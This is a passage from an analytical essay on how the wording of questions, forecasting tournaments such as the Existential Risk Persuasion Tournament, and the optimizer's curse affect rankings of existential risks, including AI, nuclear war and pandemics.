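| Weather, five outcomes of seven | 60% | 71% | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Job offer, one candidate of ten | 70% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.47 |

In the fourth row, an equal split gives 71%, so the theory predicts a higher answer for the many-outcome wording, and the researchers found one. The sports result was weak because only one of two statistical tests detected a difference. Neither test detected a difference for the business question.

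In the remaining study, people chose between a smaller certain payment and a larger uncertain one. In 2003, 23% took the uncertain payment under the two-outcome wording and 11% under the other wording. In 2025 the figures were 21% and 24%, which is not a reliable difference.

Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful because three of the four studies supported the theory. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as "mixed". There is fairly good evidence that wording changes the probabilities people state, though by less than the original study suggested. The evidence that it changes what people choose is much weaker, which matters for rankings meant to guide spending.

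### Subtracting the bias

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judged probability as a mixture of support for the event and an equal split across the categories. Their correction relies on a property they call interior additivity. In their model, the equal-split part is the same in questions with the same number of categories, so subtracting one answer from another removes it.

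The invented assessor from the earlier example illustrates this. A yes-or-no question has two categories, so the assessor's answers are now pulled toward 50%. Asked separately whether each cause would be responsible, the assessor gives AI 50%, engineered pandemics 38%, nuclear war 26% and everything else 26%, which add up to 140%. Asked about "AI or nuclear war", the assessor says 56%. Subtracting the 50% for AI removes the pull and leaves 6% for nuclear war. The same method gives 30% for AI, 18% for engineered pandemics and 6% for everything else. The four results add up to 60%, and scaling them up to 100% recovers the original beliefs of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%.

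Clemen and Ulu present preliminary evidence that their method reduces partition dependence. The method would be hard to use for very rare threats. If the assessor believed that a supervolcano had a 0.01% chance of being the cause, adding it to the question about AI should raise the answer by 0.006 percentage points, and nobody can report their beliefs that precisely. The method also recovers only the assessor's beliefs, which may be wrong.

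*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that people's lower and upper probabilities also depend on how the possibilities are divided, so asking for a range instead of a single number does not remove the effect.

### Shares and separate probabilities

In most rankings of existential risks, assessors estimate each probability separately. The students in the car experiment instead divided 100 points among possible causes, which limits how much of the result applies to those rankings. When the researchers removed three causes of car trouble from the list, the students had to put the missing 39 points somewhere, and any points they did not give to "other" raised the remaining named causes. An assessor who estimates each threat separately has no points to redistribute.

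The students' lower estimate of *any* starting failure is more relevant, because it did not depend on dividing up a fixed total. It suggests that leaving threats off a list makes the overall danger look smaller.

Asking about each possibility separately can produce probabilities that total more than 100%, because each question suggests two outcomes. If people gave the original study's median answer of 30% for each day of the week being the hottest, their answers would add up to 210%. With the replication's median, they would add up to about 166%. *Everybody Will Win, and All Must Be Hired* (2015) examines this tendency to assign too much total probability to mutually exclusive events. This tendency may also have contributed to the 150% total for causes of a global catastrophe on Metaculus.

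The equal-split formula cannot describe how specialists arrive at very small probabilities. With a weight of 0.25 on the equal split, no entry could fall below about 3% when there are eight categories, or below 12.5% when the question is yes-or-no. Ord's estimates go down to 1 in a billion, so he cannot have been averaging his beliefs with an equal split. Assessors who think in orders of magnitude might still be pulled toward the middle of the range they have in mind, but these experiments did not test that.

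Knowledge weakened the bias toward an equal split for stock indexes. Practice also weakened it in a study where people watched shapes flash on a screen and then estimated how often each had appeared; the bias was weaker among those who saw more repetitions at a slower pace. Nobody can practise on existential catastrophes in this way. Assessors can learn about asteroids from the record of impacts, but they have much less evidence to correct an initial guess about AI or engineered pandemics.

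A donor who divides a budget among the threats must again assign shares that add up to 100%, even if the probabilities came from separate questions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which about half of a large sample of university employees split their retirement money equally between stocks and bonds. A donor with the same habit would give a threat more money if it were listed as two entries, regardless of the probabilities listed.

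## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Most participants in these experiments answered questions about cars, stock indexes or the weather. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute, 89 of them were superforecasters and 80 were experts in various fields. Superforecasters are people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions a year or two ahead.

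The participants estimated the same outcomes for the same dates, so their answers are easier to compare than the published lists. The ranking of the threats still depended on the date, the outcome and the group.

### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the organisers spent about six months defining the questions. They counted a threat as causing extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive, and as causing a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years.

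The tournament ran from June to October 2022, in four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and revised its own again.

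Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasoning. Teammates voted on whose explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash.

Rewarding accuracy was harder, since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had named slow feedback as one reason why ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and scored higher the closer they came. This gives people a reason to understand opposing views, but someone can score well by predicting a mistake that everyone else makes.

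Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the results, describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same answers. That mostly didn't happen. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The experts' median was twelve times the superforecasters' at the start and still about eight times at the end.

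### Which threats the organisers asked about

The organisers chose the threats in advance. Their call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, announced a focus on AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war. In the main tournament, they asked participants to estimate the chance of extinction from AI, from nuclear weapons, from non-human causes such as asteroids, and from any cause.

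The institute left engineered and natural pathogens out of the tournament because its funders worried that discussing them could spread dangerous knowledge. It asked about them only in a later survey, which most participants answered once, without debates or a chance to revise their answers. The pathogen forecasts are therefore less comparable with the AI forecasts than they appear. The institute mentioned climate change in its call for participants but did not include it in its comparison of extinction risks.

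The institute also left out nuclear power plant accidents, "dirty bombs" that spread radioactive material, nuclear weapons tests, and accidental nuclear detonations because its experts did not think they could plausibly cause a catastrophe. It gave no probabilities for these.

### Estimates by group

These are the median estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100. The experts in each row specialize in that threat, except in the last row, which covers all experts.

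| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Non-human causes, without pathogens | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | – |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

Both groups put AI first but disagreed about second place. The experts gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction, according to the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023), which is nearly twice their figure for nuclear weapons. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. The two groups nearly agreed about non-human causes, for which the geological record gives some idea of how often dangerous events happen. Karger took this as a sign that the experts don't simply give higher numbers for everything.

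The ratios between the superforecasters' estimates for different risks roughly match Ord's for nuclear weapons and natural risks, but not for AI or engineered pandemics. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says the ratios agree, but Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is only about five times theirs. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 33 times his estimate for nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters rank nuclear war higher. Some of the difference may arise because Ord also counts collapses and dystopias that leave people alive.

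In the experts' column, AI specialists supplied the number for AI and nuclear specialists supplied the number for nuclear weapons. People who gave high estimates for one threat tended to give high estimates for the others, so a threat could rank higher in this column just because its specialists were more worried in general. The choice of experts clearly affected the estimate for nuclear weapons. The 13 nuclear specialists had a median of 0.55%, compared with 0.19% for 44 experts in other fields.

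The experts were not a random sample of their professions either. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted figures from the full results. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which existential risk is a leading concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that experts who agree to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas and so give higher estimates, but the tournament didn't test this.

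### The date and the outcome

The superforecasters' medians show how much the date matters, because here the same group answered at the same time:

| Outcome and cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction: AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction: non-human causes | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Catastrophe: AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
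| Catastrophe: nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe: non-human causes | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% |

AI ranks last of the three as a cause of extinction by 2030, behind even asteroids and other non-human causes, but first by 2050. The same forecasters would therefore give opposite advice to a donor who wanted to prevent extinction within eight years and one who cared about the whole century.

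From late 2022, the period to 2100 is about ten times as long as the period to 2030, so a risk that stays the same every year should be about ten times as large by 2100 as by 2030. The extinction estimate for non-human causes is 11 times as large, which is consistent with a constant yearly risk. The estimate for AI is 3,800 times as large, which makes sense only if nearly all of the danger comes after 2030.

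The nuclear estimates are harder to explain. The estimate for a nuclear catastrophe grows eightfold, but the one for extinction grows 74-fold. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives the implied chance that a nuclear catastrophe ends in extinction, which rises from 0.2% to nearly 2%. The superforecasters expected the number of warheads to rise only slightly, from 12,700 in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040. They may have expected deadlier weapons, but they may also have had trouble estimating such small probabilities consistently.

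Rankings also depend on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by every date, but that AI was more likely to cause extinction from 2050 on. Their forecasts for 2100 imply that a catastrophe would have about an 18% chance of leading to extinction if caused by AI, and about 2% if caused by nuclear weapons. Forecasters argued that a nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and spare people in remote places. The experts thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause either outcome, and gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe and an 8% chance of a nuclear one.

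The institute also asked participants how they would divide money and researchers among the threats. AI received the largest share in every case but one. The exception came after the tournament, when superforecasters divided $50 billion as if nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. They gave the most to nuclear risk, but still put AI first when dividing additional money or staff. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the time, which is a separate matter from how likely AI is to kill everyone.

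### How much is left for causes nobody named

The institute asked about the total risk of extinction separately, so the total can be compared with the named threats. The superforecasters' medians for the five named causes add up to 0.47%, and their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. That seems to leave 0.53% for everything else, which would rank first, above AI. For catastrophes, the named causes add up to about 8% out of a total of 9%, so only about an eighth of the total is left.

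As in the 2008 survey, however, the medians for separate threats don't have to add up to the median for the total. Suppose three invented forecasters each see a 1% chance of extinction but blame different threats:

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| B | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| *Median* | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

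The medians for the named threats add up to zero, so the whole 1% seems to come from unnamed causes, although none of the three assigned any risk to them. Real forecasts are less extreme, but a few high estimates for each threat can have the same effect, because they raise people's totals without changing the median for any single threat.

Overlap between causes, which probably inflated the Metaculus total, has the opposite effect and makes the remainder too small. It would be better to subtract each forecaster's estimates for the named threats from that forecaster's total, and then take the median of the remainders. This gives the correct answer of zero in the invented example, but it would not correct for overlap.

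The 0.53% is therefore weak evidence that superforecasters saw much danger in unnamed threats, but it is still a reason not to read the five named causes as a complete list. Ord directly estimated his two residual entries, which make up about 28% of the sum of his table.

### Disagreement within each group

The individual estimates behind these medians vary enormously. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the AI experts' estimates for that date lay between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The experts disagreed much more about 2030. The blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* shows their estimates ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

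A range depends only on the highest and lowest forecasts, so it exaggerates how far apart typical forecasters were. Even with the extremes left out, the superforecasters' estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. Forecasters generally disagreed more about AI than about nuclear war. The nuclear experts were a partial exception, but there were too few of them to conclude much.

Some participants answered with exactly zero, which is infinitely many orders of magnitude below any other answer. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, counted 7 zeros among 163 forecasts for AI, 6 of them from superforecasters, and 10 among 161 for nuclear weapons, 8 of them from superforecasters. This is surprising because superforecasters are known for using probabilities carefully, though some may have rounded down from a very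 small number.

Forecasters estimating nuclear risk could at least start from history, but they disagreed about which events to count. Those who counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one hostile use of nuclear weapons in 77 years got a chance of about 1.3% a year. Others pointed out that neither bombing killed close to 10% of humanity, and started from zero. Some of them applied the rule of three, by which something that has not happened in *n* years probably has a yearly chance below 3/*n*. This gave an upper limit of about 3.9%, but they still had to choose a number below it. One team reported that the choice of starting point could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. The Forecasting Research Institute found that uncertainty about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, was a major source of disagreement about the risk of nuclear extinction.

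For AI, forecasters had to judge a chain of events with no comparable record: whether someone would build very advanced AI in time, whether it would have a reason to harm people, and whether it could kill everyone, including people far from any city. As titotal explains, errors compound when people multiply several uncertain numbers. If an estimate is the product of five probabilities and each is three times too high, the result is 243 times too high. If the errors are independent and can go in either direction, the result is typically off by a factor of about 12.

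### Why disagreement is only a rough guide to error

The estimation error is the gap between an estimate and the true probability, measured here in orders of magnitude. Nobody can observe it for extinction, so it is tempting to use disagreement instead. A forecaster's error has two parts:

error = error shared by the whole group + the forecaster's own error

Disagreement shows only the second part. If everyone is too high by a factor of 100, they can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

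Shared errors are likely when people rely on the same sources. Karger recalled an expert in the tournament who justified a forecast by citing Ord's book. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. In titotal's account of how such a number could spread, an influential person makes a guess, a few colleagues settle near it, and others then defer to the apparent consensus. Such a group would disagree less than independent thinkers would, but it would not be more accurate.

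Disagreement can also make a median look less accurate than it is. When individual errors are independent, they partly cancel out, so the median of a widely scattered group may be close to the truth. And two people who write "1 in a million" and "1 in a billion" may both mean that they consider something practically impossible. The spread can't set an upper limit on the errors, but it is still the best available starting point for guessing their size, and a simulation of ranking a hundred threats uses it for that purpose.

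### Percentages and odds

The institute found evidence of a very large shared error when it surveyed the public. College graduates asked for estimates in percent gave a median of 5% for extinction by 2100, close to the experts' 6%. Their median for extinction from AI was 2%, the same as for nuclear weapons.

The institute then gave the same pool of people a different version. It showed them examples of low probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. It then asked them to fill in the *X* in "1 in *X*".

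| Outcome by 2100 | Answer in percent | Answer as odds, after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The medians fell by almost six orders of magnitude, so the median from at least one version must be wrong by nearly three orders of magnitude, whatever the true probability is.

Relative to the total, the risk from AI hardly changed, at 40% in one version and 50% in the other. People may have a fairly stable sense of which dangers are larger but very little idea of how large they are. That would support the use of rankings, but two questions are not enough to establish it.

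The test changed the format and the examples together, so it can't separate their effects. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in later work the institute removed the rarest examples and found that several people chose the lowest number on offer. Someone who does this for every threat gives them all the same probability, so their answers don't rank the threats. But the percentage format may have raised people's estimates, because everyday percentages are rarely far below 1%. A reader of the institute's announcement proposed separating the two causes by showing one group rare events in percent and another group common events as odds.

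When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the test on superforecasters or experts. An employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on both groups because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another reader replied that even a much smaller effect could be large. If the wording lowered the AI experts' 3% by two orders of magnitude instead of six, it would become 0.03%, below the nuclear experts' 0.55%. That would change the ranking only if the wording moved the nuclear estimate much less.

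### How accurate the forecasters were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups did much better than the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend.

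Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
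| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.6 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So the forecasters did not consistently underestimate technical change.

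These results suggest that the superforecasters based their AI risk estimates on too slow a forecast of AI progress. They don't show whether the risk estimates were too low, or by how much, because faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI will kill anyone. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. These answers would put AI further ahead in the ranking for 2100. The ranking for 2030 could change more easily, since a tenfold increase in the superforecasters' AI figure would make it equal to their figure for nuclear weapons.

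The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views about risks by 2100, so short-term accuracy did little to show whose long-term estimates to trust. The median forecast of all participants was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. This supports pooling forecasts, at least for questions about the next few years.

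Reciprocal scores seem to offer another way to choose among forecasters. The 16 superforecasters with the best scores gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the five best-scoring AI experts gave 0.24%. Both are far below the medians of their full groups. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. They may have known one another's opinions from years of discussing forecasts together.

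### Estimates since 2022

Participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.02%. In 2026 Hubinger put the chance within a decade at more than 10%, which is more than 500 times as high. One person's estimate can't show how far the typical expert's view has moved, but the gap is a reason to give the 2022 figures little weight in a current ranking.

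In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group at 0.1%. The participants spent many hours on each other's arguments but barely changed their views. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically valuable work by 2100. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. So the sceptics might rank AI low for this century and near the top for the next thousand years.

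The public's ranking of AI depends heavily on the form of the question. In the institute's survey, AI and nuclear weapons tied at a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked people in 2023 to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI. Both results can be right, because people who think nuclear war is only slightly more likely than AI to cause extinction will still pick nuclear war.

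More recent surveys have not replaced the tournament's figures, partly because they measure other outcomes. The World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, in which AI ranked fifth among risks over the next ten years, scored severity, and nobody can convert those scores into a chance of extinction. *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (2024), by Open Nuclear Network and the Forecasting Research Institute, reports estimates of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Nuclear policy experts gave a median of 5%, and a group of superforecasters gave 1%.

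In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 1.83%. The definition required more than 10% of humanity to die, or about 800 million people. The later group gave a lower probability to an event that requires only an eightieth as many deaths. Its shorter forecast period explains some of the difference, and the two groups were different people. But the event that requires fewer deaths should have the higher probability, so the gap suggests that forecasters respond to the word "catastrophe" more than to the number of deaths in its definition.

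## Statistical theory: why the top-ranked threat tends to be overestimated

Forecasters' estimates for the same threat can differ by several orders of magnitude, so many of them must be far from the truth. Even if the estimates for each threat are too high as often as they are too low, the estimate at the top of a ranking still tends to be too high. This effect is called the optimizer's curse.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. An estimate is unbiased if its errors would average zero over many repetitions. Smith and Winkler define an option's "true value" as the value analysts would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. For a threat, that is the probability such analysts would give.

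### The proof

Suppose an assessor ranks several threats. Let A be the threat with the highest estimated probability and B the threat that is actually the most probable. A and B may be the same threat.

- A's estimate is at least as high as B's, because A has the highest estimate of all.
- A's true value is no higher than B's, because B has the highest true value of all.

The error is the estimate minus the true value, so A's error must be at least as large as B's:

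(A's estimate − A's true value) ≥ (B's estimate − B's true value)

The estimate for the truly largest threat has an average error of zero, because the estimates are unbiased and nobody used them to pick out that threat. The top-ranked threat's error is always at least as large, because its estimate is at least as high and its true size is no greater. Its error therefore averages zero or more. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out, the average is exactly zero only if the highest estimate always belongs to the best option, which here means the largest threat.

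The top estimate tends to be too high even when the assessor has ranked the right threat first. If the estimate for that threat had been too low, another threat would often have ranked first instead.

### How large the effect is

Smith and Winkler give an example with three options that are all worth exactly zero. The errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

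The effect grows with the number of options. The table also shows the effect for threats, using the logarithm of each threat's probability as its value. A standard deviation of one order of magnitude means that about two-thirds of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth.

| Equally probable threats | Average error of the highest estimate, in standard deviations | Overestimate if the standard deviation is one order of magnitude | Overestimate if it is two |
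|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 times | 13 times |
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 times | 50 times |
| 10 | 1.54 | 35 times | 1,200 times |
| 30 | about 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The figure for 30 comes from a textbook by Russell and Norvig, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Equal true values are the worst case. If one threat really is far more probable than the rest, errors seldom push another above it. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with evenly spaced true values, but a mistake in their simulation made the effect look too small. They published the right figures in a correction in February 2007:

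| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard deviations | Average overestimate, 2006 | Average overestimate, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

If three threats are a factor of ten apart and the errors have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the assessor ranks the right one first 73% of the time. The top estimate is still about 3.5 times too high on average, whereas the 2006 figure implied only 1.7 times. Ben-Haim (2019) reprints the old numbers in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

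Shared errors also weaken the curse. In another of Smith and Winkler's examples, two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the higher estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If both errors always go the same way, choosing between the two adds no bias. Similarly, an assessor who underestimates humanity's ability to recover from disasters may overestimate every threat by a similar factor, which would not move any one threat to the top of the ranking.

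### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

The winner's curse in auctions is an older idea, which Thaler (1988) traces to a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. When several companies bid for the right to drill on the same land, the oil is worth the same to all of them, but each makes its own estimate of that value. The company with the highest estimate tends to win and pay too much. Thaler suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class of students. The average bid will probably be lower than the value of the coins, and the winning bid higher. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, showed experimentally that the winner's curse depends on how uncertain the value is and how many people bid.

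When many people bid on a jar of coins, the person who most overestimates its value tends to win. The optimizer's curse can affect a single person who estimates many things and picks the one with the highest estimate. The winner of the jar can count the coins and discover the mistake, but nobody can check the probability of an existential catastrophe like this, so an assessor could overestimate the top threat for decades without finding out.

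The statistician Andrew Gelman says in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the two have a similar mathematical structure. Gelman stresses that picking the option that looks best may still be the right decision given what is known, even though its estimated value will be too optimistic.

Gelman had studied a related problem with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007, without knowing of Smith and Winkler's work. In their version, someone makes many separate choices between two options and then estimates the value of the whole plan. Each choice adds some upward bias, and the biases add up. For example, a donor might pick the better-looking of two projects for each of ten threats and then sum the expected benefits. If the two projects in each pair are equally good, each choice adds an average of 0.56 standard deviations of bias, so the total is too high by an average of 5.6 standard deviations.

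### How to shrink a noisy estimate

To correct the overestimate, Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, the distribution of probabilities the assessor expects for a threat before examining the evidence about that threat. This moves the estimate toward the middle of the prior, and noisier estimates move further. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and Smith and Winkler describe it as "disciplined skepticism".

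Because existential risks differ by many orders of magnitude, the calculation is easier with logarithms to base 10. A probability of 1% becomes −2, and 1 in a million becomes −6. Let θ be the logarithm of a threat's true probability and *x* the logarithm of the estimate, and assume that:

- across threats, θ follows a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *t*²;
- the error, *x* − θ, follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance *s*².

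A plausible value of θ should be close both to the prior mean and to the estimate. Under Bayes' rule, the most plausible value is the one that minimises

(θ − *m*)²/*t*² + (*x* − θ)²/*s*²

At the minimum, (θ − *m*)/*t*² = (*x* − θ)/*s*². Solving for θ gives

adjusted value = *m* + [*t*²/(*t*² + *s*²)] × (*x* − *m*)

Estimates vary partly because the threats really differ (*t*²) and partly because assessors make mistakes (*s*²). The fraction in square brackets is the share of the variation that is real. Multiplying the estimate's distance from *m* by this fraction gives the adjusted value's distance from *m*. If the estimate has no error (*s* = 0), the adjusted value equals the estimate. If *s* equals *t*, the adjusted value is halfway between the estimate and *m*.

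Choosing the threat with the highest adjusted value does not bring the curse back, provided the prior and the error variances are right. One reader of Muehlhauser's post objected that it should, because the adjusted values are only a new batch of estimates. But under those conditions, each adjusted value is the average true value of all the threats that would have received the same estimate. The assessor chooses using only the estimates, which the adjusted values already take into account, so the chosen threat's true value matches its adjusted value on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves this and also shows that choosing by adjusted values leads to better choices on average.

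If all the estimates have the same error variance, they all move the same fraction of the way toward *m*, so their order stays the same. A donor would expect less from working on the top threat but would still choose it. When some estimates are noisier than others, the order can change.

### A case where the order reverses

We can compare a speculative threat, whose estimate rests largely on argument and judgment, with a grounded one, whose estimate rests largely on data or tested theory. We assume that the prior is centered on 1 in a million (*m* = −6) and that the true probabilities have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (*t* = 1).

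| | Speculative threat | Grounded threat |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1% (*x* = −2) | 0.1% (*x* = −3) |
| Standard deviation of the error, *s* | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the distance kept | 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 | 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 |
| Adjusted value | −6 + 0.2 × 4 = −5.2 | −6 + 0.5 × 3 = −4.5 |
| Median probability | 0.6 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Expected probability | 5 in 100,000 | 12 in 100,000 |

The speculative threat starts out ten times as probable as the grounded one. After the adjustment, its median is only a fifth as high.

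The adjusted values are medians, so the true probability is equally likely to be higher or lower. A donor who wants to prevent as much expected harm as possible needs the expected probability, which is the average over the values the true probability might have. The two can differ greatly. If a threat's probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, the average is about 1 in 200, while the midpoint on the logarithmic scale is 1 in 10,000.

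After the adjustment, the remaining variance is *t*²*s*²/(*t*² + *s*²), or 0.8 for the speculative threat and 0.5 for the grounded one. For a bell curve on this scale, the base-10 logarithm of the expected probability is the adjusted value plus 1.15 times the remaining variance (1.15 is half the natural logarithm of 10). This gives −4.28 for the speculative threat and −3.92 for the grounded one, or expected probabilities of about 5 and 12 in 100,000. The grounded threat still ranks first, but its lead falls from fivefold to about twofold because the speculative threat's probability has a greater chance of being far above its median.

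The assessor had to assume *m* = −6 and *t* = 1, and other values can change the order again. This table gives probabilities per 100,000, counting any value above 100% as 100%:

| Prior | Speculative, median | Grounded, median | Speculative, expected | Grounded, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = −6, *t* = 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| *m* = −4, *t* = 1 | 25 | 32 | 210 | 120 |
| *m* = −6, *t* = 2 | 10 | 25 | 900 | 210 |

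The grounded threat has the higher median under all three priors, but the speculative threat has the higher expected probability under two of them. With *t* = 1, the speculative threat has the higher expected probability when the middle of the prior is above about 1 in 66,000 (*m* = −4.8).

### The dispute over priors

Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Chris Smith, a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagreed in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay on the website Coverage Critic. He takes the curse seriously but thinks that donors usually lack the data to correct for it. An organisation can build a prior from long records of its estimates and their results, but nobody has such records for unprecedented events.

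Chris Smith borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman. It means replacing a hard problem with a solution that looks simple but depends on something people don't have, in this case a well-founded prior. The essay also shows how unreliable guesses about such events can be. Smith imagines being asked for the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a brain on a computer) within a lifetime, and answering 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, then compromising on 1 in 1,000. If *m* came from a guess like that, it could easily be wrong by enough to reverse the ranking in the example above.

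Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, suggested relying on intuition for the prior, because intuition may draw on more information than anyone can write down. Chris Smith agrees that intuitions deserve weight, but doubts they correspond to a definite distribution. People who can describe their prior can do the calculation, but Karnofsky thought an explicit calculation was rarely reasonable.

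GiveWell's experience supports the objection. GiveWell can draw on trials of many health programmes, which provide far better evidence than anyone has about existential risks. But it says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it doesn't know whether its approach to the optimizer's curse is correct, because it typically cannot observe the true values.

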